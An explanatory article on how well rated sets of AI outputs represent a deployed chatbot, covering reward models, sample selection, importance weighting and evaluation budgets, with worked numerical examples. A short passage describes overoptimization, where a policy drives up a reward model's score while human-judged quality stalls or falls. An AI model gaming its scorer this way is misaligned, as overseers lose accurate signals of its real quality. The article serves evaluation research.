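# Do rater-scored sets of model outputs represent how a deployed model behaves?

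## What is a rated evaluation set, and what would it have to represent?

A rated evaluation set is a fixed collection of prompts and AI outputs, with people's judgments of those outputs. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use rated sets to measure how good or safe a model is, and to train and check the automatic scorers that guide further training. The outputs come from a *reference pool*, a stock that several models, and sometimes human writers, produced earlier. The model that the public ends up using may not have contributed any outputs to the pool.

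Researchers describe a model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each context. After release, the model receives contexts (questions, documents, half-finished conversations) and produces some outputs far more often than others. Those contexts and outputs, in their real proportions, make up its *deployment distribution*. Whether a rated set represents the deployed model depends on how the judgments on the set relate to the judgments people would give on that distribution.

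### One prompt on its way to a score

Suppose a research team collects four replies to the prompt "My landlord has kept my deposit for two months. What can I do?" An older chatbot offers sympathy and recommends a lawyer. A newer one writes a numbered plan with a draft letter. A third cites a legal deadline that does not exist in the tenant's country. The team hires a paralegal to write the fourth. Raters then see the replies two at a time and pick the better one, a choice called a *preference comparison*. The usual reason for asking for choices, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

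Suppose ten raters compare the plan with the sympathetic note, and seven choose the plan. The newer chatbot then wins 70% of the comparisons on this prompt, and its average over a thousand prompts is its *win rate* against the older one. The team can use the choices to calculate this rate or keep them as training data for a scorer. Many rating forms collect more than a bare choice. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, though people who train scorers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss.

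A real example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries judged replies from 21 language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) reproduce one of its comparisons in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred GPT-4. Because this record covers only two replies from two models, we can't infer from it what a chatbot released in 2026 would write or whether the rater would like it.

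### From choices to a reward model

The scorer that developers train on such choices is a *reward model*. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, so that it can score any output at all. To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two hang together, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every output has a hidden reward r, and the chance that output 1 beats output 2 is the logistic function of the difference:

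P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the plan has a reward of 2 and the sympathetic note a reward of 1, raters choose the plan about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the percentage depends only on the difference between the rewards. Since raters compare replies to the same prompt, we can't tell from their choices alone whether a 2 on the landlord question is better than a 1 on a question about bread.

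Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices the raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With a reward of 2 for the plan and 1 for the note, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked the plan and 1.31 if the rater picked the note.

The outputs can also be movements instead of text. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies simulated agents. The overseer compares two short stretches of movement, and the formula uses the sum of the rewards over the steps in each stretch. The counterpart of a chatbot's output habits is the agent's *visitation distribution*, which describes the situations the current agent gets into and the actions it takes in them.

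### Why the outputs move and the set does not

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that made reward models important. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out its three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning).
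2. They draw pairs of replies from that fine-tuned model, ask people to choose, and fit a reward model to the choices.
3. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty holds the policy near the fine-tuned model it started from.

Step 3 is meant to change the policy, but the comparisons from step 2 stay the same. Suppose the fine-tuned model drafted a letter for one landlord question in twenty, and raters liked the letters. After step 3, it drafts one nearly every time, and the letters are longer and cite statutes by number. The rated set contains only a handful of letters, none of which cites a statute, so the reward model has to extrapolate on the replies that the policy now gives most often.

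Ackermann and colleagues describe the usual result, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the underlying mismatch the reward-model generalization gap. This is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the outputs that produced its training data and how well it predicts them on the outputs of the optimized policy. The penalty in step 3 limits the policy's drift but has to allow some, because the purpose of step 3 is to change the policy.

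*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only a preference set collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which gathers more comparisons as training proceeds. Online collection narrows the gap between the rated outputs and the trained model's behavior, but does not quite close it, because training on the last batch of comparisons changes the policy again.

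Outputs are *on-policy* if the policy under study produced them and *off-policy* otherwise. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning researchers reserve "on-policy" for data from the exact current version of an agent, while people who tune language models on preferences also use it for outputs from the same edition or family of models. The strict sense is safer for judging whether a set represents a model, because even last month's checkpoint is a different policy, and the size of the difference has to be measured.

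### Scoring a model and testing a scorer

Lambert notes that when a company shows its users two replies side by side, it may train future models on their votes or only use the votes to compare existing models. The criteria for a good rated set depend on which of these uses it is meant for.

When a rated set is used to estimate how good or how safe a model is, the proportions of different kinds of reply in the set matter. In the invented example, one stored reply in four contains a made-up legal deadline. If the deployed model makes up a deadline once in five hundred replies, the set's 25% error rate is useless as an estimate of the model's behaviour, even if the raters judged every reply correctly.

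Reward models are tested differently, usually by *static accuracy*, the share of comparisons in a fixed set that the reward model puts in the same order as the labels do. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind, with 1,865 prompts and replies from 20 models or from human writers. In most categories, the reward model scores four replies to each prompt and passes if it scores the one correct reply highest, so guessing earns 25%. To get enough factually wrong replies, the team instructed models to include subtle errors. These replies can't show how often those models err, but they are a reasonable test of whether a reward model detects subtle errors, provided that the planted errors resemble the ones it will have to score in use.

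Similarly, a set used to train a reward model has to contain the distinctions that the policy will later depend on, but not necessarily in the proportions found in everyday use.

### What can differ from deployment

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the win rate of one policy over another. It is the probability that a reply from the first policy is preferred to a reply from the second, averaged over prompts and over both policies' replies. The formula is a useful checklist for a rated set, which has to supply the prompts, the replies and the preferences, any of which can be wrong.

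A rated evaluation set would have to represent the contexts in which people use the deployed model. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from real chats that users had agreed to share. Such prompts are better than ones researchers invent, but people who share their chats with researchers may not ask what a bank's customers ask. Context also includes earlier messages and any documents the user supplies. A tenant, for example, might paste in the lease and reach the deposit question only in the ninth message, after an argument about the first eight.

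The pool's outputs, written by its contributors, include some that the deployed model would never write and don't show some of that model's habits. Even when the same kinds of reply appear in both the pool and deployment, their proportions can differ greatly.

**Opponents.** A win rate depends on the opponent. The newer chatbot's 70% over an outdated rival might fall to 40% against a current one. Results against one opponent would carry over to the next if every model had a single underlying strength. The Bradley-Terry model makes this assumption about outputs. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, it can express only preferences that fit a single reward and are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

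Groups of raters can violate that quite easily. Imagine three people ranking a brief reply, a thorough one and a warm one:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brief | thorough | warm |
| 2 | thorough | warm | brief |
| 3 | warm | brief | thorough |

Each of the three raters is consistent, but by two votes to one they prefer the brief reply to the thorough one, the thorough one to the warm one, and the warm one to the brief one. Which reply wins therefore depends on which two are compared. Most users of a released chatbot see only one reply, with no alternative beside it.

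**Raters and their instructions.** The standard model treats all raters as sharing one set of preferences. Liu and colleagues object that raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this can produce a policy that suits the intended population badly. Lambert lists some known habits of raters, including a preference for long answers, certain formatting and answers that agree with them. He leaves open whether paid workers follow their written instructions or their own values, and how far their choices carry over to users. Raters are also in a different position from users, since a rater with a minute to spend may well miss that the legal deadline is invented, while the tenant who relies on it will find out.

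### A deployed model is more than its weights

A model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, only partly determine what users see. The company running the model normally puts a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions, in front of each conversation, and it may connect tools such as web search. It also picks sampling settings, which control how the software draws words from the probabilities that the weights assign. If the model gives "yes" a 70% probability and "no" 30% at some point in a reply, one setting produces "yes" 70% of the time and another produces it every time. Some systems use what Liu and colleagues describe as best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several replies and the user gets only the one that a reward model scores highest. The company may also update the weights later without changing the product's name.

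Any of these changes the policy. For example, Malik and colleagues produced the planted errors in RewardBench 2 by adding a system prompt, without changing the weights. Labeling a reply with only a model's name therefore doesn't identify the policy that produced it, and the policy behind a pool's replies can differ from the product's even when both run on the same weights.

### Stored outputs and fresh answers

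Some evaluations keep only the prompts fixed. The new model answers each prompt, and raters or another language model score its answers. These scores are much better evidence of how the new model behaves than scores for other models' replies, as long as the evaluators run it with the system prompt, tools and settings that users will get. In public "arenas", the prompts are new as well, because visitors type their own and vote between two anonymous models, but the opponents and the voters can still be unrepresentative.

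The drawback of using fresh answers is that raters must score new ones for every model and every update, whereas they need to score a pool of stored outputs only once. Reward models differ slightly because they score outputs but don't write them. A fresh evaluation set for a reward model therefore needs new replies from the policy it will judge, with new labels.

Fixed prompts are also a bigger problem in long conversations. A recorded chat about the deposit contains the old model's replies and the tenant's reactions to them. A new model that answers only the last message is continuing a conversation that its own replies might never have led to.

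## How are the outputs in a rated set chosen?

A company may have millions of replies but only enough money to rate a few thousand, so the result depends a good deal on how it picks them. Selection methods differ in the *inclusion probability* they give each output, which is the chance that the output ends up in the set. An output will be too common in the set if its inclusion probability is high compared with how often the deployed model produces it, and it can't appear at all if that probability is zero.

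### Samples from one model

The simplest procedure is to run one model on a list of prompts, with the settings its users get, and keep every reply. Each kind of reply then appears about as often as the model produces it, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the model's error rate on those prompts. However, the sample can miss rare failures. If the model makes up a legal deadline once in 500 replies, a sample of 200 replies has a 67% chance of containing no made-up deadline. This procedure also yields many close pairs, because two replies by the same model to the same prompt tend to be similar.

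A *stratified sample* can include enough outputs of a rare type to study them. The team splits the outputs into groups and draws a set number from each. Suppose a company has logged 100,000 replies, of which 2,000 answer legal questions, and its raters judge 500 legal replies and 500 others. They find errors in 100 of the legal replies and in 10 of the others. The raw error rate of 11% is far too high for the product as a whole, but the team can correct it using the known inclusion probabilities (1 in 4 for a legal reply, 1 in 196 for any other). Weighting each legal reply by 4 and each other reply by 196 gives an estimate of 100 × 4 + 10 × 196 = 2,360 errors in 100,000 replies, or about 2.4%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have contained only about 20 legal replies, too few to learn much about them.

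The weighting works because the team fixed the probabilities itself and gave every logged reply some chance. A *convenience pool*, which researchers put together from whatever outputs they have at hand, offers neither guarantee. Nobody knows what chance a reply had of ending up in it, so nobody can work out how many replies in use it stands for, and collecting more of the same doesn't help. (When the sample comes from a different model, the corresponding correction is the importance weight, which needs both models' probabilities for each output.)

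### Pools of several models and human writers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early rated set that mixed outputs from several sources. The team, at OpenAI, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and collected about 64,800 comparisons of summaries. The summaries for each post came from the current policy, the fine-tuned model it had started from, various baselines and the post's own author, among other sources. The team says it had no "systematic plan" for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time.

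According to the published counts, about 44% of the pairs used to train the last reward models include a summary written by the source text's author, not by a model. About 41% compare two summaries from the same policy. Roughly two in five include a summary from one early model with 1.3 billion parameters. None include summaries from the final policies, whose summaries are the paper's main result, because the team could train those policies only after the reward model existed.

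Some of this imbalance was deliberate. Most batches contained comparisons between a fine-tuned baseline and the authors' summaries, so that the team would notice if the raters' standards drifted over the months, and the standards stayed about constant. Because the counts show which policy produced which outputs, a researcher could still reweight the pool, for instance to count the early model's outputs less, but the pool would still contain no outputs from the final policies.

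For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) picked 17 models, including GPT-4, Google's Bard and ten from the family around Meta's LLaMA. They drew four different models at random to answer each of about 64,000 prompts, so each model had a 4 in 17 chance (about 24%) of answering any given prompt. They deliberately included models of several sizes from the same family, because a reward model could learn to score style instead of quality if replies in one family's style were always worse. GPT-4 scored all four replies to a prompt together.

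The selection probabilities in this design are known only within the pool. A researcher can reweight the 17 models to any mix but can't draw conclusions about other models, because the team picked the 17 by hand and no other model had a chance of being selected. Since the four models drawn are always different, the set never compares two replies from the same model, which is the comparison a reward model must make repeatedly when training a single policy.

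### Keeping the high scorers

Researchers can also choose outputs for rating by best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n outputs a reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues used values of n from 8 to 512, and the selected outputs make up part of their training data.

If the set keeps only the highest-scoring of eight outputs, and no two outputs tie, the kept output comes from the model's lower-scoring half only when all eight do, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening. It comes from the top tenth 57% of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. The set therefore has far too many outputs that the reward model scores highly and almost none of the mediocre ones that a user would often get. The scores also come from one particular reward model. If it overrates long replies, long replies fill the set, and a rater may never see the short ones that were just as good.

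Best-of-n moves a policy less than one might think. Stiennon and colleagues measure the move by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give the same outputs with the same probabilities and grows as they part. For best-of-n it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.2 for n = 8 and only 5.2 for n = 512. Their policies trained by reinforcement learning reached values as high as 19. So a pool of best-of-512 outputs, costly as it is, can still be a long way from what a fully trained policy writes.

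Pairing rules can have a similar effect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compares several rules for choosing two replies from a pool. One rule, taken from UltraFeedback, has a judge score four random replies, then pairs the best with a random one of the other three. The best of the four is always included, and each of the others is included a third of the time. A more extreme rule pairs the best reply in the whole pool with the worst, so the replies in between are never included. It also requires more scoring, because a judge must score every reply in the pool first.

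### Picking pairs on which reward models disagree

Labels are expensive, and predictable ones are mostly a waste of money. Selection by disagreement therefore picks outputs that get different scores from an *ensemble*, several reward models that train on the same comparisons but end up slightly different. Different scores mean that the comparisons so far have not settled how good the output is.

Melikidze and colleagues set out the procedure in detail. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families supply candidate replies to each prompt. The ensemble consists of small networks on top of one shared language model, whose own weights stay fixed. Then, for each batch of prompts:

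1. Every network scores every candidate. The average of the scores is the candidate's estimated reward r, and their standard deviation σ measures the disagreement.
2. The program gives each candidate a range, from r − βσ to r + βσ, where β is a constant that the researchers choose.
3. For each pair it works out the highest and lowest probability that one reply beats the other, by putting the ends of the two ranges into the Bradley-Terry formula.
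4. It picks the pair with the widest gap between those probabilities, and a judge compares the two replies. (The team used a large language model as the judge.)
5. The ensemble trains on all the comparisons so far, and the next batch begins.

The numbered plan for the landlord problem has an estimated reward of 2 and the sympathetic note has 1, both with σ = 0.2. With β = 1, the plan's chance of beating the note lies between 65% and 80%, a range of about 16 points. Two more unusual replies, one in verse and one laid out as a table, both have an estimated reward of 1 with σ = 1. The poem's chance of beating the table lies between 12% and 88%. The judge gets this second pair because its range is wider.

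A set built this way has too many outputs that are unusual for the ensemble, such as odd formats or topics that earlier batches missed. It has too few ordinary outputs and too few on which all the networks make the same mistake, because agreement on a wrong score looks the same as agreement on a right one. Networks that share a base model may well share such mistakes.

The set also can't be reweighted by inclusion probability afterwards, because the program picks one pair with certainty given the ensemble's current state and gives all the others no chance. Melikidze and colleagues also tried rules that draw at random from the ensemble's range of possible rewards. These give more pairs a chance of selection, but the chances still change with every batch. Two of their rules select for a large predicted gap in quality instead of disagreement. These two did better in their training trials, but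 they fill the set with pairs in which one output is clearly better.

### Diversity, planted errors and hard cases

Choosing for diversity means including many kinds of output, rather than matching how often each kind occurs in use. Cui and colleagues did this for UltraFeedback by using a range of models and adding a randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to be truthful, to the system prompt behind each reply. Melikidze and colleagues do much the same with their 30 models. This is sensible for training a scorer that has to handle many styles, but the resulting set represents actual use badly. Pythia-12B, a small open model from early 2023, answered as many UltraFeedback prompts as GPT-4, apart from random variation, and even GPT-4's replies were generated with a system prompt that ordinary users didn't have.

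A team can deliberately produce failures that are too rare to wait for. Malik and colleagues asked models for subtle factual errors, and also had a language model alter prompts slightly so that the replies would miss what the user had really asked. Planted errors take little effort to produce, and the team knows roughly where they are, but they over-represent the mistakes that a model makes on request. A model told to get the landlord question wrong might change 30 days to 60, while a model that errs without being told to might correctly quote the law of another country, which is a different kind of error for a scorer to catch.

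To build a set of hard or adversarial cases, people look for prompts that current models fail on, or keep the pairs that current scorers get wrong. The set then has too many failures by design, and which failures it contains depends on the systems used for filtering. Suppose two scorers are each right on 80% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated. If researchers keep only the pairs that the first scorer gets wrong, it scores 0% on the new set and the second still scores 80%, even though they are equally accurate overall. In the same way, a set filtered against last year's scorers can exaggerate how much this year's have improved, so evaluators should say which systems they filtered against.

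### Dropping the pairs that divide raters

Many teams clean their data by discarding comparisons on which the raters disagree. Malik and colleagues do something similar with their factual questions, keeping a label only if two language-model judges agree. With human raters, this kind of filtering can remove a large share of the data. In the summarization project, members of the research team agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, so requiring two of them to agree would have removed more than a quarter.

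The quarter of pairs removed by a filter for rater agreement isn't random. Stiennon and colleagues print one of the pairs that split their raters. A woman writes that shopping for a wedding dress makes her anxious because her mother left when she was 14, and that her bridal party is also giving her trouble. One summary covers both worries but claims she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. The filter deletes pairs like this one and keeps those where one summary is both more accurate and more complete, so the remaining pairs never test how a scorer trades accuracy against coverage.

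To see how much this can matter, take a scorer that orders 90% of clear pairs correctly and 55% of close ones. If c is the share of clear pairs in the set, its static accuracy is

0.90c + 0.55(1 − c)

On a set filtered down to clear pairs it scores 90%. Where 60% of the pairs are clear it scores 76%, and where only 20% are clear, as may happen when both outputs come from one model, it scores 62%. Nothing about the scorer has changed. Add a second scorer, right on 85% of clear pairs and 70% of close ones, and even the ranking depends on the filter:

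| Share of clear pairs | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 85% |
| 60% | 76% | 79% |
| 20% | 62% | 73% |

A team that tested on the filtered set would pick the first scorer, which is the worse one for pairs from a single model.

One good reason to filter out close pairs is that their labels are noisy. If raters split 55 to 45 on a pair and the set records one rater's choice, even a scorer that always picks the majority's preference will match the record only 55% of the time. A low score on close pairs therefore partly reflects disagreement among raters. But a team can address this without deleting any pairs, by recording how the raters split and reporting accuracy on clear and close pairs separately. Anyone who knows the mix of pairs in their own application can then weight the two results to match. If the close pairs are deleted, their inclusion probability is zero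 and no weighting can restore them.

Filtering also works poorly when there are few raters. If three raters must all agree, a pair that divides the wider public 60 to 40 still passes 28% of the time by chance, while a pair that divides it 90 to 10 fails 27% of the time. To tell the two apart with any confidence, a team needs more ratings of each pair, so it can rate fewer pairs on the same budget.

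### More items or more raters?

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025; final version March 2026) studied how to split a fixed budget between the number of items (N) and the number of ratings per item (K). It used five sets of ratings. Two of them, JobsQ1 and JobsQ3, hold answers to different questions about the same job-related tweets. The other three are Toxicity (107,620 social media comments), DICES (350 chatbot conversations rated for safety) and D3code (4,554 items that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness). The sizes of these three come from *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026).

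Real sets rarely have hundreds of ratings per item, so the researchers built a simulator. It fits a statistical model to the answers in a dataset, then generates as many new items and ratings as needed. It also generates the output of two imaginary machines, one worse than the other by a controlled amount, which a good test should detect. The researchers varied the total budget N × K from 100 to 50,000 ratings and K from 1 to 500, and checked when the difference became statistically significant, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the machines were equally good.

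The best split turned out to depend on the measure. *Accuracy* asks only whether a machine's answer matches the raters' most common one. *Total variation* compares the whole spread of answers, as the share of them that would have to change category for the machine's spread to match the raters'. For one fixed difference between the machines, these were the smallest budgets that sufficed, with the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget:

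| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Ratings per item | Total variation: budget | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Korn and Welty say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that a team often needs more than ten. The table supports this for a team that cares about the spread of opinion, but for plain accuracy it mostly supports using fewer raters per item and more items. In one set of simulated tests on the Toxicity data, again with 2,500 ratings in all, the better machine came out ahead on accuracy 86% of the time with one rating for each of 2,500 comments, and only 23% of the time with 250 ratings for each of ten comments. The exception is JobsQ3, which has 12 answer categories, so a few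 ratings may not show which answer is the most common.

Other studies support a similar conclusion but don't settle the number. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which examined seven datasets, also found that a fixed budget can be more effective with as many as 100 ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for raters' habits that carry over from item to item. Accounting for them makes differences between models harder to establish, so budgets have to grow. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one way of making a machine worse and that their lab could not afford to collect ratings to test the simulator's advice. In their data, raters sorted single texts into categories, so applying the figures to comparisons between two replies requires a further assumption.

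The study also takes the items as given and doesn't cover which model wrote them, who selected them or what the selection left out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, separates reliability from validity. Reliability is roughly how far differences in score reflect real differences between models rather than chance, and validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to. Extra raters help with reliability. Dividing the budgets in the table by the ratings per item gives the number of items, which can be very small. The best total-variation test on the Toxicity data had 120 people rating about eight comments, and on JobsQ3 a single tweet received nearly the whole budget. That can be enough to show that one simulated machine is worse than another, but it can't cover what a chatbot's users ask or how it answers them.

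## When does a score on a fixed pool equal the deployed model's score?

A pool's score and a deployed model's score average the same ratings over different outputs. Let r(x, y) be the average rating, from 0 to 1, that people give to output y in context x. The *deployed score* V averages it over the contexts that users bring and the outputs that the deployed model produces there:

V = Σ p(x) π(y | x) r(x, y)

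Here p(x) is the share of real use that context x accounts for, and π(y | x) is the probability that the deployed model responds with y. The *pool score* V₀ is the same sum with the pool's own shares of contexts, p₀(x), and its own probabilities of outputs, q(y | x):

V₀ = Σ p₀(x) q(y | x) r(x, y)

To keep the arithmetic short, take a single context and sort the outputs into three kinds:

| Kind of output | Average rating | Share of the pool | Share in deployment |
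|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hedged | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Confidently false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The pool score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65. The deployed score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.41. The scores differ because false outputs make up a far smaller share of the pool than of what users get, even though the raters made no mistakes.

If the pool has the same contexts and outputs as deployment, in the same proportions, the two scores must be equal. They can also be equal by accident. A pool with 62% hedged outputs, 38% false ones and no correct ones would score 0.41 too, so a matching average is weak evidence that a pool resembles the model.

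### Reweighting the pool

A team can sometimes get from the pool's ratings to the deployed score without rating any new outputs. Take one term of the deployed sum, then multiply and divide it by the pool's probability for the same context and output:

p(x) π(y | x) r(x, y) = p₀(x) q(y | x) × [p(x) π(y | x) / (p₀(x) q(y | x))] × r(x, y)

The fraction in square brackets is the *importance weight* w(x, y). Adding up the left side over all contexts and outputs gives the deployed score, and adding up the right side gives the pool's average of weight times rating:

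V = average over the pool of w(x, y) r(x, y)

In the example, the weights are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for correct outputs, 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for hedged ones and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for false ones. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.41, which matches the deployed model's score. The method is the same as for a stratified sample of a company's logs, except that the probabilities depend on what two sources tend to write instead of being set by the team.

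The division only makes sense if q(y | x) is above zero for everything the deployed model can write. This is the *overlap* condition. Suppose the pool has no false outputs. The correct and hedged outputs contribute 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36 to the deployed score, but the false outputs, which are the other half of what the deployed model writes, have no ratings. They could add anything from 0 (if raters would score them all 0) to 0.5 (if raters would score them all 1), so the team knows only that the score lies between 0.36 and 0.86. More ratings of correct and hedged outputs would not narrow this range. If we assume raters would never prefer a false output to a hedged one, the false outputs add at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the upper limit drops to 0.66.

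The team also needs the probabilities. Anyone with a language model's weights can compute the probability that the model would write a stored text, but many companies don't release these probabilities, and none exists for a reply written by a paralegal. The team can instead estimate the ratio with a classifier trained to tell pool outputs from deployed ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, a good classifier estimates a 5 in 6 chance that a false output came from the deployed model. That is odds of 5 to 1, so the weight is 5. The ratio for contexts, p(x)/p₀(x), is often harder to get, because the company may be the only one that knows what its users ask.

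Lastly, r(x, y) has to be the same function for the fixed pool and the deployed model, so a rating can depend only on the context and the output. This condition fails, and reweighting the outputs doesn't fix it, if raters know which model wrote a reply, if their standards shift between the old batch and the new one, or if the deployed model's users want different things than the raters do.

Even when all this holds, unequal weights cost precision. The usual measure of the cost is the *effective sample size*:

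(Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights average 1 and their squares average 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.78, so 1,000 ratings are worth about 1,000/2.78 ≈ 360. The number falls this much because only about 100 of the ratings are for false outputs, which make up half of what users see. The formula is a rule of thumb because it uses only the weights, not how much raters differ over each kind of output.

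### Can a static corpus identify deployment risk?

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that static corpora can't, in general, represent how a deployed model behaves. Principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" often conflict or fail to settle a case, so the model has to interpret them. When it receives a vague request, it may ask a question, give a tentative answer or refuse, and each choice reflects an interpretation. These choices appear only in the model's own outputs.

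The paper then defines two risks for any *loss*, a number between 0 and L_max that says how badly an output goes wrong. The on-policy risk is the average loss over prompts and the model's own responses. The off-policy risk is the average loss over the same prompts and the responses in a fixed corpus. The gap between them is at most

2 × L_max × TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of responses, or half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. In the three-kinds example, let the loss be 1 minus the rating. The on-policy risk is 0.59 and the off-policy risk 0.35, a gap of 0.24. The total variation is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the bound allows a gap of up to 0.8. (For a loss that is never negative the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and 0.4 is a valid bound.) A bound like this can reassure a team when it is small. When it is large, the team learns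 only that the corpus might mislead.

Razeghi concludes that corpora of paired responses "cannot, in general, identify deployment-time quantities" that depend on what the model would write. In statistics, to *identify* a quantity means to be able to work it out from unlimited data. The claim is right for a corpus on its own. The same corpus is compatible with a model that invents legal deadlines in half its replies and with one that never does, since neither wrote any of it. But people who evaluate a model usually have the model as well as the corpus. If they can calculate the probabilities of the responses under both the model and the corpus distribution, and overlap holds, the weighted average of the corpus losses equals the on-policy risk, so unlimited corpus data would identify it. The paper discusses neither reweighting nor overlap, and its claim would be false without the words "in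 general".

Some of the quantities Razeghi lists don't need a rated corpus. A team can measure how often a model asks a clarifying question by running it on a thousand prompts and counting. Multi-turn conversations are harder because the weights have to cover every reply so far. A team can avoid weighting outputs by replaying recorded conversations and generating new replies, but the user's messages stay as recorded.

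The bound also doesn't cover differences in prompts, because it assumes that both risks use the same ones. Razeghi says paired corpora meet this condition automatically because they keep each prompt fixed. That is true if the on-policy risk means the model's risk on the corpus's prompts. If the public sends different prompts, the risk in deployment can differ from both of these risks, even when the responses match perfectly.

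### Win rates depend on the opponents

When the ratings are win rates, r(x, y) is an average over whatever opponents the team chose:

r(x, y) = Σ m(z | x) P(y beats z)

where m(z | x) is the share of comparisons in which z is the opposing output.

Suppose that the ratings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 are the chances that a correct, a hedged and a false output beat an old chatbot. Against a newer rival that usually gives a direct, correct answer, the chances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Compare the deployed model with a more cautious one, whose outputs are 10% correct, 60% hedged and 30% false:

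| Opponent | Deployed model's win rate | Cautious model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 41% | 47% |
| Newer rival | 21.5% | 18.5% |

The order reverses because hedging is enough to beat the old chatbot but seldom the newer one. Reweighting the model's own outputs can't fix this because it doesn't change the opponents. If the records show which opponent each output faced, the team can reweight the opponents too, but it can't use those weights to estimate the model's score against an opponent that the pool never included.

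### Why the weights become extreme on long texts

A real chatbot has more possible replies than anyone could list. It writes each reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so the reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its weight is the product of one ratio per token. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which needs such weights to train models on replies from earlier versions, notes that small deviations per token multiply and that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with the length of the text.

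It takes very little difference between two models for this to matter. Suppose the new model is either 10% more or 10% less likely than the old one to write each token, with equal chances and independently at each step. The weights average 1 at any length, but their squares average 1.01 to the power of the number of tokens:

| Length of reply | Average squared weight | What 1,000 ratings are worth |
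|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.7 | 370 |
| 500 tokens | 145 | 7 |
| 1,000 tokens | about 21,000 | less than 1 |

At 1,000 tokens, a typical reply has a weight of about 0.007. The average weight is 1 only because a few replies have enormous weights, and these are so rare that the sample probably contains none of them. The estimate is then far too low. The effective sample size calculated from the sample can never fall below 1, so it doesn't show how severe the problem is.

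Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried the method on real chatbot replies in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They had five set-ups answer the same 4,961 opening prompts from the public site Chatbot Arena. One set-up, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, supplied the stored replies. The four to be scored were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a set-up designed to be unhelpful. The study used GPT-5's scores as the truth instead of human ratings.

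Except for the copy, the effective sample was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the replies, or roughly 20 to 35 of them. The copy's weights should all have been 1, because nothing had changed, yet its effective sample was only 26%. The pair suspect mismatches in how the software splits text into tokens, or interfaces that don't return the same probabilities twice. Whatever the cause, the probabilities assumed to be known were unreliable, even with open models.

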